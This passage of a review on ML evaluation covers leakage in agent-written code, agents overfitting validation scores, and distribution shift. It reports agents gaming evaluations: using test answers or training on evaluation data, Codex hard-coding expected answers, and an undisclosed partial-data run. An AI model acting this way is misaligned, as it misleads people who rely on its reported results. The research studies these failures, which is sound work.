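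### Why the folds agree

People often take similar scores across folds as a sign that a result is reliable. But if an agent makes the same mistake before creating the folds, every fold contains it:

score of one fold = true performance + leak + random noise

Suppose the true AUC is 0.80, the leak adds 0.05 to each fold's score, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. The five folds might score 0.84, 0.84, 0.85, 0.86 and 0.86. Their average is 0.85, with an apparent standard error of about 0.0045, so the true value is about 11 standard errors below the average. Averaging reduces the noise but not the error from the leak. Repeating the cross-validation with new random seeds would make the wrong estimate look even more certain.

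Intervals based on the spread between folds are too narrow even without a leak, because the folds share training rows. In Roth's tests of correct cross-validation, the usual 95% interval contained the AUC measured on separate data only 55% of the time.

Averaging the fold models' predictions doesn't help much, because all five models have learned to rely on the same leaked column. Blending can make things worse by combining a leaky model with sound ones. Suppose an agent has nine sound models with an out-of-fold log loss of about 0.30 and one leaky model with 0.10. Greedy ensemble selection will start with the leaky model and give it most of the weight, even though its score is the least trustworthy.

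### Leakage in code written by agents

Agents inherited these mistakes from people. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 survey of leakage in published science found 294 affected papers in 17 fields, and their running list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by mid-2024, according to Roth's *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026). *scicode-lint* (2026) reports that 45% of the MRI studies in one meta-analysis of brain-imaging research used procedures consistent with leakage. Roth argues that language models repeat such mistakes because leaky code is shorter and common in their training data. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show how often agents leak.

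In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether two systems that carry out research and write papers about it used test labels to raise their scores. They secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a sound model could not be expected to exceed 80% or 70% accuracy, respectively. A clearly higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels. They found no such case. One run of the system Agent Laboratory exceeded the limit, with 71% against 70%, but it had used only part of the data and didn't disclose this in its paper. However, nine of that system's 20 runs scored below 60%, where a small leak could easily have gone unnoticed. The method also couldn't detect leaks between training and validation data.

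Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, ran their agent on 20 research tasks, and it beat the best recorded result on 11. After a manual audit, they judged six of those results clean. In two of the others, the agent had used the test answers or trained on the evaluation data. The remaining three relied on models whose earlier training may have given them an unfair advantage. All five involved language or code, for which ready-made data and models are plentiful online. These tasks are a poor guide to how often leakage occurs in a contest with hidden labels and no internet access, but they show that a record score alone is weak evidence of a better method.

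Nam and colleagues built a leakage checker into MLE-STAR after seeing leakage in its scripts. Before a script runs, a language model extracts the code that prepares the data, checks it for leaks and rewrites it if there are any. In one example, the original script filled missing values with medians from the combined training and test data, and the checker changed it to use only the training data.

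They also used the practice contest about spaceship passengers to show what can happen without the checker. The agent created input features from the label it was supposed to predict. Its refinements raised validation accuracy from 81.9% to 86.8%, but test accuracy fell from 80.3% to 73.4%, because the labels behind those features don't exist for test rows. An agent guided by the validation score would have kept this change as an improvement.

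This is only one contest, and Nam and colleagues don't report how often the checker found leaks or how many it missed. Because the checker examines only data preparation, it could easily miss in-sample stacking or early stopping on the reported fold. It also can't prevent another leak, described by Jin and colleagues, in which an agent's web search returns the winning solution to the contest it is working on. Nam and colleagues compared MLE-STAR's solutions with Kaggle discussions, using a language model as the judge, and concluded that the solutions were sufficiently novel.

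A perfect validation score can also come from an ordinary bug. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe an agent in a contest to predict which of two chatbots' answers a person preferred, or whether the person called it a tie. The agent's code stored the true outcomes as names, such as "winner_model_a", although a comment in the code described them as the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The code then passed those numbers to the scoring function as the possible labels. None of the names matched these labels, so the function returned a log loss of 0.0, a perfect score, for any predictions. Giving each outcome a probability of one-third should have scored about 1.10.

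This was a bug in the evaluation rather than a leak, because no label had reached the model, but it would mislead a search in the same way. Every fold would give the same score, and no working script could score higher than the broken one. AIRA2 guards against this by scoring solutions in a separate program, with labels that the agent cannot see.

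## Do ML agents overfit the scores they search on?

An inflated validation score does no harm if the agent still submits its best solution, but further searching is harmful when it raises the validation score and no longer improves predictions on new data. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting when it comes from repeatedly using the same held-out data to choose between models. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) counts a higher development score as success only if the gain also appears on held-out data.

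Three studies have tested whether agents overfit in this way, and their findings appear to conflict. In 2025, Toledo and colleagues reported systematic overfitting. In March 2026, a group that included many of the same researchers blamed unreliable scoring instead. Three months later, Bertran and colleagues found almost no overfitting on eight datasets until they gave agents the validation data itself. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who calculated the scores, which rows they used, and how much the agents could see.

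### People reused test sets for years with little harm

Researchers worried about overfitting to test sets before ML agents existed, because they had compared image classifiers on the same few test sets for almost a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) checked two popular test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by collecting new images, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and running existing models on them.

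On new test images, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 for ImageNet. The drops could come from overfitting to the old images, harder new images or chance. Chance explains little, because a score on 10,000 new ImageNet images is usually within a percentage point of the true value.

To separate overfitting from difficulty, Recht and colleagues compared models with each other. If researchers had been fitting the old test images, the newest models should have lost the most, since they followed the most rounds of tuning. In fact the models with the highest original scores tended to lose less. On CIFAR-10, the relationship was roughly:

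new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

The best model scored 98.4% on the old images and 95.5% on the new ones, while an older design fell from 93.0% to 84.9%. The best model's lead grew from 5.4 points to 10.6. On ImageNet, each additional point on the old images corresponded to an average of 1.11 points on the new ones. On both datasets, the models ranked in nearly the same order on the old and new images. The new images were probably harder. This comparison would not reveal overfitting that affected every model equally, but such overfitting wouldn't mislead anyone about which model was better.

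Kaggle allows a cleaner test because it usually splits public and private rows at random, so neither part should be harder. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In most of the 34 competitions that used accuracy, the average public and private scores were within 2 percentage points of each other, and the private average was higher about as often as the public one.

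Five of the 34 had larger gaps, all with an obvious explanation. One had a split that wasn't random, one had only 90 public test rows, and two had private sets of 209 and 100 rows. The last had about 4,000 test rows, but they came from only seven people. Based on these results, Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test rows as a reasonable minimum for guarding against adaptive overfitting.

They did find signs of mild overfitting. Gaps between public and private scores were too large for their simple model of chance to explain more often than expected, especially among the top 10% of submissions. But in the four competitions scored on accuracy that had the most submissions, one with over 35,000, the effect among top entries was at most about one percentage point. *Kaggle Chronicles* likewise reports that public and private scores generally move together, though both can vary considerably.

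This evidence may not apply to agents. Kaggle calculates every public score itself, on the same rows, and never shows the labels. An agent such as AIDE writes its own scoring code, can choose a new split for each script, and has the validation labels on disk.

### Rising validation scores without more medals

Toledo and colleagues ran AIDE and three of their own AIRA agents on MLE-bench Lite for the usual 24 hours. Each script the agents wrote calculated its own validation score, which another language model read from the script's output.

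If AIDE's validation scores had been its test scores, its medal rate would have kept rising for the full 24 hours. Its actual medal rate levelled off and even fell slightly.

They then measured how many more medals the agents would win if they could see the test scores. No contestant could do this, but the gain gives a rough upper limit on what better selection could achieve. The table shows the gain when test scores replaced validation scores both during the search and in the final choice.

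| Agent | How it chooses what to improve | Gain in medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Always the script with the best score | 16.6 points |
| AIRA, greedy | The same rule, with better prompts and memory | 15 points |
| AIRA, evolutionary | Samples from a population, favouring high scores | 12.4 points |
| AIRA, Monte Carlo tree search | Sometimes tries less promising branches | 9.4 points |

AIDE's normal medal rate was about 40%, so test scores would have raised it to about 56%.

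The agents could get much of this gain without changing the search. When they searched with validation scores as usual and used test scores only to choose the final script, their medal rates rose by 9 to 13 points. This was the whole gain for the evolutionary and tree-search agents, and more than 60% of it for the two greedy agents. The agents had often already written a script that would have scored better on the test set than the one they submitted.

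However, these figures overstate the harm from overfitting, because the best of many test scores is partly due to luck. A better experiment would choose the script using half of the test rows and score it on the other half.

In a test closer to a practical remedy, Toledo and colleagues took the three scripts with the best validation scores and counted only the best test result among them, which improved performance by about 10%. Part of that gain must again come from having three chances to be lucky. But the scripts with the best validation scores also did better than the same number chosen at random, so the validation scores were informative as well as noisy. An agent that can submit only once could instead average the three scripts' predictions to depend less on any one of them.

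Toledo and colleagues found stronger evidence of overfitting when they repeated the experiment with 90 hours per run and ten runs per competition. AIDE's medal rate levelled off as before. The tree-search agent improved for about 50 hours and then got worse. The greedy AIRA agent peaked at a medal rate of about 53%, 6 points above the best 24-hour result, and then also declined. Validation performance, however, kept climbing. Better prompts seem to have delayed the overfitting but not prevented it.

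### What changed when the agent stopped scoring itself

Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected that unreliable scoring caused much of this decline. They gave their next agent, AIRA2, an evaluation protocol that works as follows:

1. Before the search, a separate program randomly divides the labelled data into a training set (80%), a search set (10%) and a selection set (10%). Every candidate in every run uses the same division.
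2. The agent sees only the training labels. When it hands in a solution, the outside program runs it in a separate container and returns its score on the search set.
3. When the search ends, the program chooses the final solution by its score on the selection set, which has played no part until then.
4. That solution predicts the test set without retraining on the 20% of labelled data held back.

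They compared AIRA2 with a version that lacked this protocol, so that scripts again reported their own scores on splits that could change. The experiment used 30 MLE-bench competitions of mixed difficulty, eight graphics processors and Gemini 3.0 Pro as the language model. These are the average percentile ranks:

| Time | With the protocol | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
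| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

Hambardzumyan and colleagues write that the protocol added 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72, but the averages in their results table imply gains of about 15.0 and 19.7. Each average has a standard error of roughly 4 points, so the benefit is well beyond noise on either set of figures. AIRA2 improved even though it gave up a fifth of its training data. With the protocol and one graphics processor, it scored 56.8 at 24 hours, the same as with eight processors and no protocol.

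The improvement after the first day looks real. All six configurations that kept the protocol gained 1.2 to 6.7 points between 24 and 72 hours. In the main configuration, the average rank rose in 24 of the 30 competitions, stayed the same in four and fell in two.

In the table, the performance of the version without the protocol stays mostly the same, although Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe it as getting worse over time. Its average rank worsened by only half a point after the first day, and its medal rate rose from 46.5% to 47.5%.

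The protocol's benefit was already 16.5 points after three hours. If the main problem were that a long search gradually fits the validation rows, the benefit should start small and grow. Eight processors can produce many candidates in three hours, so ordinary selection bias may explain some of the early difference. But a difference this early also suggests faults that can occur at any point, such as a lucky split, a misread score or the bug that gave every set of predictions a perfect log loss.

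### Is it noise or overfitting?

Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that the earlier agents suffered from noisy, inconsistent evaluation and had not memorised their validation data. If AIRA2 had been overfitting the search set, choosing the final solution by search score should have given worse test results as the run went on. Test results kept improving, and choosing by the untouched selection set instead made only a marginal difference. Even choosing by test score would have added only about 4 percentile points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72. They don't rule out true overfitting once agents have more computing power.

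This is good evidence that AIRA2 did not badly overfit its search set, but weaker evidence about what went wrong in earlier agents, because the comparison removed the whole protocol at once. The separate selection set probably contributed little, since choosing without it worked nearly as well. The benefit could have come from the fixed split, the hidden labels, the outside scoring or some combination.

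Changing splits may not have been the main cause of the damage. In Schneider and colleagues' tuning experiments, using a new random split for every configuration widened the gap between validation and test scores, yet led to better choices. Faulty self-reported scores seem a likelier main cause, because a single false perfect score can stop all progress in a run. To test this, one could keep the agent's changing splits but have an outside program do the scoring.

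The disagreement is also partly about words. An agent that chooses a script because its random split happened to be easy has selected for luck without memorising any rows, and the score won't repeat. Toledo and colleagues would count this as overfitting, while Hambardzumyan and colleagues call it evaluation noise. The distinction affects the choice of remedy. If the scoring is unreliable, fixing it lets the agent search for longer. If the agent has already learned all it can from a fixed validation set, it needs new data or should stop sooner.

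A fixed 10% split also gives much noisier scores on small datasets than cross-validation on all the rows. In such cases, it may be better for the outside program to run cross-validation itself, using the same folds for every candidate.

### Why a short recipe is hard to overfit

Bertran and colleagues wanted to know why reusing validation data often does little harm. They gave Claude-based agents eight tasks, including income prediction, image classification and language modelling. Each agent repeatedly edited a training script, and an outside program returned one validation score per attempt. The validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, except in the language-modelling task, which used 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

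Some agents made several hundred attempts. On all eight tasks, their validation scores stayed close to their scores on separate test data.

Their explanation is that successful solutions have short descriptions. Suppose someone fixes a model before seeing *n* validation examples, and its loss on each example lies between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its validation loss differs from its true loss by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2*n*ε²). With *M* possible models, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most *M* times as large. Setting 2*M* exp(−2*n*ε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives the limit from the coin-tossing example, √(ln(2*M*/δ) / (2*n*)).

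The limit holds however cleverly the agent searches, provided that everything it learns from the validation data reaches the final model through one of *M* possible messages. For a message of at most *B* tokens from a vocabulary of *V*, there are no more than *V*^(*B*+1) possibilities, so with probability 1 − δ:

gap ≤ √( [(*B* + 1) ln *V* + ln(2/δ)] / (2*n*) )

For a 32-token description and a vocabulary of 100,000, the limit at 95% confidence is about 6 points with 50,000 validation examples and about 20 points with 5,000. Both limits are far too large to confirm a small leaderboard gain. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, whereas real descriptions use a much smaller set of machine-learning terms.

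They therefore tested the idea directly by trying to rebuild the solutions:

1. Whenever the first agent reached a new best validation score, another agent read its records and summarised the solution in at most 32 tokens.
2. A fresh agent received that summary and the training data. It had no access to the validation data, the original code or the records.
3. The fresh agent trained a model, and an outside program compared its validation score with the original's.

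The rebuilt model came within 5% of the original's score, or beat it, at 38 of 41 such checkpoints. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Doubling the summaries to 64 tokens also gave 38 successes. A typical 64-token summary, for classifying the sentiment of short texts, named a small pretrained language model and listed settings such as the learning rate and batch size.

The fresh agents needed the summaries. With an empty one, they performed about as well as the first agent's initial attempt. In the language-modelling task, 16-token summaries were enough to maintain performance, but it dropped sharply with 8 tokens, which were too few to include details such as the batch size.

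Because of the 5% allowance, this test could miss overfitting of one or two points. If the original model had a validation accuracy of 94%, a rebuilt model with 89.5% would still pass.

The experiment also provides little evidence about large ensembles. Each GPU training run had a limit of five to ten minutes, which favours compact recipes. A stack of 150 models with finely tuned weights might be impossible to describe in 32 tokens, even if its predictions were excellent. In that case, a failed rebuild would reflect the solution's complexity and would not prove overfitting.

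### Searching with one bit of feedback

Bertran and colleagues also limited what the agent could learn during the search. After each attempt, the agent found out only whether its new model had beaten the previous best, not its score. The idea comes from *The Ladder*, whose leaderboard updates only when a submission improves on the best so far, but then releases a rounded score.

On all eight tasks, agents with one-bit feedback did as well on the test data as agents with full scores, or slightly better. Most useful choices apparently made a large enough difference that the agents didn't need exact scores. Someone fine-tuning blend weights for gains in the fourth decimal place might lose more from having only one-bit feedback.

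One-bit feedback also makes it easier to calculate how much an agent could have learned. Bertran and colleagues set a limit of 50 attempts and seven improvements. The first attempt always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat, so the other six can occur at any of the remaining 49 attempts. That gives about 14 million possible patterns, or roughly 24 bits of information. By comparison, the coin-tossing contestant described earlier could use 400 bits to fit the public labels.

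With 5,000 validation examples, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap to 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh, with 95% confidence that all seven limits hold at once. For accuracy, a sharper inequality reduced the limits to between about 0.6 and 2.5 points, depending on the dataset and checkpoint. Bertran and colleagues observed differences of at most 1.9 points between validation and test accuracy.

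These margins were narrow enough to confirm that the best models had improved on the early ones, but they would often be too wide to show which of two strong contest entries is better. The guarantee also requires the experimenter to fix the limits on attempts and improvements before the search starts.

### Agents that could read the validation data

To check that their test could detect overfitting, Bertran and colleagues then made overfitting easy. They let the agents open the validation examples and labels, and told them to maximise validation accuracy above all else. For several tasks, they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. For CIFAR-10, for instance, they cut the validation set from 5,000 images to 200 and made 10% of the labels wrong.

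The agents soon trained on the validation data, some by fine-tuning their models on it and others by mixing it into the training set. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the test result. In a typical run, the two results moved together at first, then the validation result kept improving while the test result stalled or got worse.

The rebuild test, now with summaries of up to 128 tokens, flagged all 38 of these checkpoints. It also flagged 6 of the other 64, so its specificity, the share of acceptable checkpoints it passed, was 91%.

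The perfect detection rate is not very surprising, because the fresh agent had no validation data and so could not repeat a trick that relied on training on it. Overfitting would be harder to catch if an agent picked whichever of 1,000 reasonable scripts happened to score best, because the gain might be only a point or two. The experiment also changed the agents' instructions and their access at the same time, and for some tasks the data too, so it doesn't show how often an agent with ordinary instructions would exploit validation labels it could read.

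### Where the studies agree

The results fit together better when arranged by how the scoring worked:

| Experiment | Who calculated the score | Validation data | Result of searching longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toledo and colleagues | The agent's own script | Splits made by each script | Test performance stalled, and in some longer runs fell |
| Hambardzumyan and colleagues, without the protocol | The agent's own script | Splits that could change | Test performance stalled |
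| Hambardzumyan and colleagues, with the protocol | An outside program | A fixed 10%, labels hidden | Test performance rose for 72 hours |
| Bertran and colleagues, scores only | An outside program | A fixed set of at least 5,000 examples, hidden | Validation and test scores rose together |
| Bertran and colleagues, full access | Agents could read the labels | Sometimes as few as 200 examples | More than a third of checkpoints overfitted by over 10% |

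Agents overfitted little when an outside program scored them on fixed, hidden rows, much as Kaggle scores people. This pattern is only suggestive because the studies used different agents, tasks and measures, but the comparison within AIRA2 supports it more directly.

Outside scoring on a fixed dataset is not enough to prevent overfitting if the dataset is tiny. *cua-speedrun* (2026) describes a coding agent that looked for a way to test computer-using AI models on fewer tasks. It had to choose 32 of 107 tasks and predict each model's score on the full set from those 32. It had results from six models, and each candidate method had to predict each model's score after fitting to the other five. The validation set therefore had only six examples, however many tasks each model had attempted. Over 34 candidates, the average validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh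 model, kept hidden throughout, the error went from 3.90 points to 4.00. One test model can't show that the method got worse, but there was no sign of the improvement seen in validation.

A quick substitute for the real score can also mislead a search. In *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026), several methods chose image transformations by training a network for one pass through the data, although the goal was good accuracy after twenty. On one dataset of house numbers, the quick score had a correlation of 0.76 with the final result. With one network on CIFAR-10, the correlation was close to zero. There, brute-force search through thousands of candidates found the highest quick scores of the five methods but the lowest final accuracy. Language models that proposed between 10 and 270 candidates avoided this, but the experiment had no control to show whether better proposals or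 fewer comparisons made the difference. An agent that saves time by scoring scripts on one fold or a few training passes runs the same risk.

Coding agents with direct access to the expected answers can overfit even when they aren't told to maximise the score at all costs. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, asked two agents to identify Quran verses in 258 imperfect speech transcripts. The evaluation reports included the expected answers. In each of its three runs, Codex wrote between 19 and 41 verse numbers directly into its program, largely to fix individual transcripts. Claude Code did this in none of its three runs. Codex's average error score was 0.007, compared with 0.078 for Claude Code.

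In a second round, the researchers added a held-out test set, removed the answers from the reports, told both agents about the split and isolated the runs from each other. The memorisation disappeared, though the results don't show which change was responsible. Codex's new programs still did better than Claude Code's at finding and separating verses in the held-out transcripts, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121. The memorised answers had greatly exaggerated Codex's earlier lead, but its general method was probably also better than Claude Code's.

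## What can a higher score hide when the data change?

An agent can avoid every leak, fit no noise and still submit a model that fails in use, because validation and test scores measure performance only on data like those already collected. Distribution shift occurs when the data a model receives in use differ from the data used to train and score it. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner, or shoppers may change their habits.

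### Why random splits miss a shift

A random split gives each row the same chance of landing in any fold. The held-out rows therefore come from the same hospitals, cameras and months as the training rows, in roughly the same proportions. Let *P* be the distribution of the collected data, *Q* the distribution of future cases, and ℓ the loss of model *f* on one case:

loss on collected data = E_*P*[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)]

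loss on future cases = E_*Q*[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)]

Cross-validation with random folds estimates only the loss on collected data. More rows make that estimate more precise but give no information about how *Q* differs from *P*. A randomly chosen test set has the same limitation, even if nobody has looked at it.

For the same reason, scores on MLE-bench, whose contests draw training and test data from the same distribution, are weak evidence of how a model handles shift. However, Chan and colleagues split some of the data by patient or date rather than by single row. They held out 10% of the patients in a lung-disease contest, the last seven days of purchases in a fashion retailer's contest, and whole dates in a smartphone-location contest. Those tasks test whether a model works on new patients or the following week's data, but not whether it works at a new hospital or a year later.

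### Two pipelines at three hospitals

Suppose three hospitals each supply 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia. Hospitals A and B use a portable bedside machine for 90% of the pneumonia patients and 10% of the others. Hospital C uses it for half of each group.

An agent compares two pipelines. The lungs-only pipeline blanks out everything in the image except the lungs and is right 80% of the time at every hospital. The whole-image pipeline can also identify the machine that took the image and, from the lettering in the corner, the hospital it came from.

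With random folds, the whole-image pipeline trains on images from all three hospitals. It learns to predict from the machine at A and B, where that is right 90% of the time, and from the lungs at C. Leave-one-site-out validation trains on two hospitals, scores on the third, and repeats this for each hospital. Suppose the whole-image pipeline relies on the machine at any hospital it was not trained on, because that pattern is easier to learn than the look of diseased lungs. It would then still score 90% at A and B, but only 50% at C.

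| Pipeline and validation method | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs only, random folds | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80.0% |
| Whole image, random folds | 90% | 90% | 80% | 86.7% |
| Lungs only, leave one site out | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80.0% |
| Whole image, leave one site out | 90% | 90% | 50% | 76.7% |

The whole-image pipeline scores 6.7 points higher than the other pipeline with random folds, but 3.3 points lower when tested on hospitals it wasn't trained on. The agent would be right to submit the whole-image pipeline to a contest with a random test set, but a fourth hospital would have good reason to prefer the other one.

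Three hospitals are still too few to show which pipeline is better. The whole-image pipeline's average has a standard error of about 13 points, and adding a fourth hospital like A would tie the two pipelines at 80%. The 50% at hospital C is more informative than the average because it shows that the model can fail completely at a new site.

### Errors that averaging cannot remove

The portable machine is a shortcut feature, a pattern that predicts the label in the collected data for a reason that may not hold elsewhere. In every fold, most portable images from A and B show pneumonia, so a network trained with another random seed, or on another four-fifths of the rows, will probably learn the same shortcut.

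Suppose each of *M* models makes an error of *c* + *e*ᵢ on a case, where all the models share *c*, and the *e*ᵢ are independent with mean zero and variance *v*. The expected squared error of their average prediction is:

*c*² + *v*/*M*

On familiar data, *c*² might be 0.02 and *v* 0.05. Averaging five models then lowers the error from 0.07 to 0.03, a cut of 57%. At a hospital where the shortcut fails, *c*² might rise to 0.20. Averaging then lowers the error from 0.25 to 0.21, a cut of 16%. The ensemble still beats a single model by 0.04, but its error is seven times what it was on familiar data.

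Adding a model that doesn't use the shortcut would help at the new hospital, but an agent that fits blending weights on random folds will tend to give such a model little weight, because it scores 80% on those folds and the other models score 86.7%. Agreement between the ensemble's members is also weak evidence that they are right. Five networks that all rely on the type of X-ray machine will give the same wrong diagnosis for a healthy patient's portable X-ray.

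Random folds may not distinguish a model that relies on a shortcut from one that doesn't. *External Validation of an Ensemble Model for Automated Mammography Interpretation* (Hsu, Hippe and colleagues, 2022) calls this problem underspecification. Two models can score equally well on internal data even though one has learned the signs of disease and the other a confounding factor.

### Do ensembles hold up on shifted data?

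In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared ensembles of ten networks with several other methods on distorted images. They applied 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images. Every method lost accuracy as the distortion grew, but the ensembles stayed the most accurate. Ensembles of five networks gave most of the benefit, although larger ensembles, of up to 50, did slightly better.

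Temperature scaling fitted to ordinary validation images gave well-calibrated probabilities on ordinary test images, but calibration error rose sharply on distorted ones. An agent that calibrates its final blend on random folds could therefore submit probabilities that are well calibrated on the leaderboard but badly overconfident in use.

Newer experiments show a similar pattern. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), an ensemble scored 95.2% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 57.5% on the most heavily corrupted ones. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from under 1 percentage point to about 21. It was still the most accurate of the four methods compared. In *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025), an ensemble's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 73.1% under the mildest corruption to 36.0% under the worst. Its lead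 over packed ensembles, which need less computation, grew from 5.0 points to 7.2.

The advantage of ensembles is less consistent outside image classification. *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes* (2025) reports that an ensemble was the most accurate of three methods at every level of shift on a classification task. On a regression task, the ensemble's error was stable under shift but consistently higher than the other two methods'. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that, for models of linked data, five-member ensembles gave uncertainty estimates little better than a single model's, with or without a shift.

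An ensemble could do better on shifted data because averaging specifically protects against shift, or only because it was more accurate to begin with. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller and colleagues found that, across many kinds of model, accuracy on the original data closely predicts accuracy on shifted data. If averaging gave special protection, ensembles would do better on shifted data than this relationship predicts.

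Abe and colleagues ran this test with 137 single models for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. An ensemble did about as well on shifted images as one would expect from a single model with the same accuracy on ordinary images.

The ensemble members also disagreed more on shifted images than on ordinary ones, but the single models were less certain about the shifted images too. Among images on which single models were equally uncertain, the members disagreed about as much on ordinary images as on shifted ones, so their disagreement seemed to add little warning beyond the single models' own uncertainty.

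Ovadia and colleagues found that doubling the width of their single networks did not improve accuracy under medium or heavy distortion. This seems to conflict with Abe and colleagues' claim, but that claim concerns models that match the ensemble's accuracy on ordinary images, and the wider networks may not have done so. On this evidence, the gain from averaging usually persists when the data shift, but averaging does not replace training on more varied data.

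### Test-time augmentation under shift

Test-time augmentation can also help on shifted data. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (2025) tested it with conformal prediction, which outputs a list of classes meant to include the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. On corrupted ImageNet images, augmentation shortened the lists for every type of corruption, and they included the correct class as often as before. *Class-Invariant Test-Time Augmentation for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports better results on new kinds of image, using alterations designed to preserve an image's class.

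However, augmentation can itself shift the data, which is how Medeiros explains the large losses on small medical images. With 25 copies of each blood-cell image, ResNet-18 fell from 95.7% to 90.1% when the copies differed only in brightness, contrast and blur. It fell to 88.1% with flips, rotations and crops, and to 85.4% with both kinds of change.

A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. Medeiros recalculated the averages that batch normalisation uses from the altered images. With ten copies plus the original, this cut the loss on blood cells from 7.2 points to 1.3. On bowel tissue it made the results worse, perhaps because those altered images differed too much from the training images.

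An agent can test augmentation on its validation images, but that doesn't show whether the gain will hold when the data change. Averaging predictions over mirrored images may help with photographs taken from odd angles, but it won't remove the X-ray shortcut, because a mirrored portable X-ray still looks like a portable X-ray.

### Better models often stay better

A good leaderboard score is still useful evidence of how a model will perform on new data, because models often keep their ranking even when every score falls. Recht and colleagues found this with their new ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images. Miller and colleagues also found a strong relationship between scores on the original and new data for satellite images and wildlife cameras, but a weaker one for some artificial corruptions and for tissue slides from different hospitals.

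Medical studies give mixed results on whether models perform worse on outside data. *Multi-institutional Prognostic Modeling in Head and Neck Cancer* tested models from a challenge on three outside datasets. Performance fell on two of them, but the ranking stayed fairly consistent, and the challenge winner still ranked first on two of the three. *Disease classification via interpretable machine learning based on multi-center routine coagulation test* describes models trained on data from eight hospitals that performed at least as well on data from two others as in cross-validation. Tree ensembles remained among the best.

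*Machine learning based outcome prediction of microsurgically treated unruptured intracranial aneurysms* reports that the models that performed best on the internal test set were always outperformed by other models on external data. For one outcome, the best internal model had an external AUC of 0.58, compared with 0.62 for plain logistic regression. Data shift may not be the only cause, since selection bias may also have raised a model's internal ranking.

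A strong correlation between scores on the original and shifted data, across models that range from poor to excellent, is also little help in ranking two top models whose scores differ by 0.001. A large lead on the original data is much more likely to remain after the data shift than a small one.

### Competition winners on new data

The Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge, a contest to detect breast cancer in screening images, drew 126 teams, according to *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms*. The organisers combined 11 models from the leading teams into one ensemble. The ensemble had an AUC of 0.90 on patients from Washington State, where the training data came from, and 0.92 on patients in Sweden.

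The ensemble had performed well in Sweden, but when Hsu and colleagues then ran it on 37,317 examinations from a more diverse group of women in Los Angeles, the AUC fell to 0.85. All three groups had similar imaging equipment, so equipment is unlikely to explain the drop.

In Los Angeles, the ensemble still beat every one of its members, whose AUCs ranged from 0.77 to 0.83, with a mean of about 0.80. Averaging was therefore still worthwhile, but it didn't make the ensemble good enough to replace radiologists. With its threshold set to catch 83% of cancers, the same rate as the radiologists, the ensemble would wrongly flag about 30% of healthy women, compared with 7% for the radiologists.

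Among women who had already had breast cancer, combining the ensemble with the radiologist's opinion gave worse results than the radiologists achieved alone. The combination missed 40% of cancers, compared with 15% for the radiologists, and wrongly flagged 20% of healthy women, compared with about 6%. Hsu and colleagues point out that surgical scars can look like tumours, and that the public datasets used to train most of the models usually left out women who had had breast cancer. This looks like an error shared across the ensemble, because eleven models trained on few images of scars can easily make the same mistake.

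Rankings changed sharply between the public and final tests in a contest to detect deepfakes, which are videos altered or generated by AI. Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) describes a final test on 10,000 unseen videos, including clips from the internet and kinds of distortion absent from the public test set. The best accuracy on the public set was 82.56%, but the winner's accuracy on the final set was 65.18%. The final top five had ranked 4th, 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th on the public leaderboard.

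Meta reports that ensembles were useful in the contest, yet none of the 2,114 participants reached 70% on the unseen videos. All five winners still came from the top 2% of the public ranking. The public score was a good guide to strong entries but a poor way to choose among the leaders.

### When the order survives but the decisions fail

The effect of a shift also depends on the metric. *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from hourly hospital records. Teams had training data from hospital systems A and B, but none from C. The organisers ranked entries by a utility score that rewards early warnings and penalises false alarms and missed cases. A model that never raises an alarm scores 0, and the best possible model scores 1.

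The table shows how closely the ranking of entries at one hospital system matched the ranking at another. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

| Hospital systems compared | Ranked by AUC | Ranked by utility |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.973 | 0.949 |
| A and C | 0.938 | −0.033 |
| B and C | 0.947 | 0.013 |

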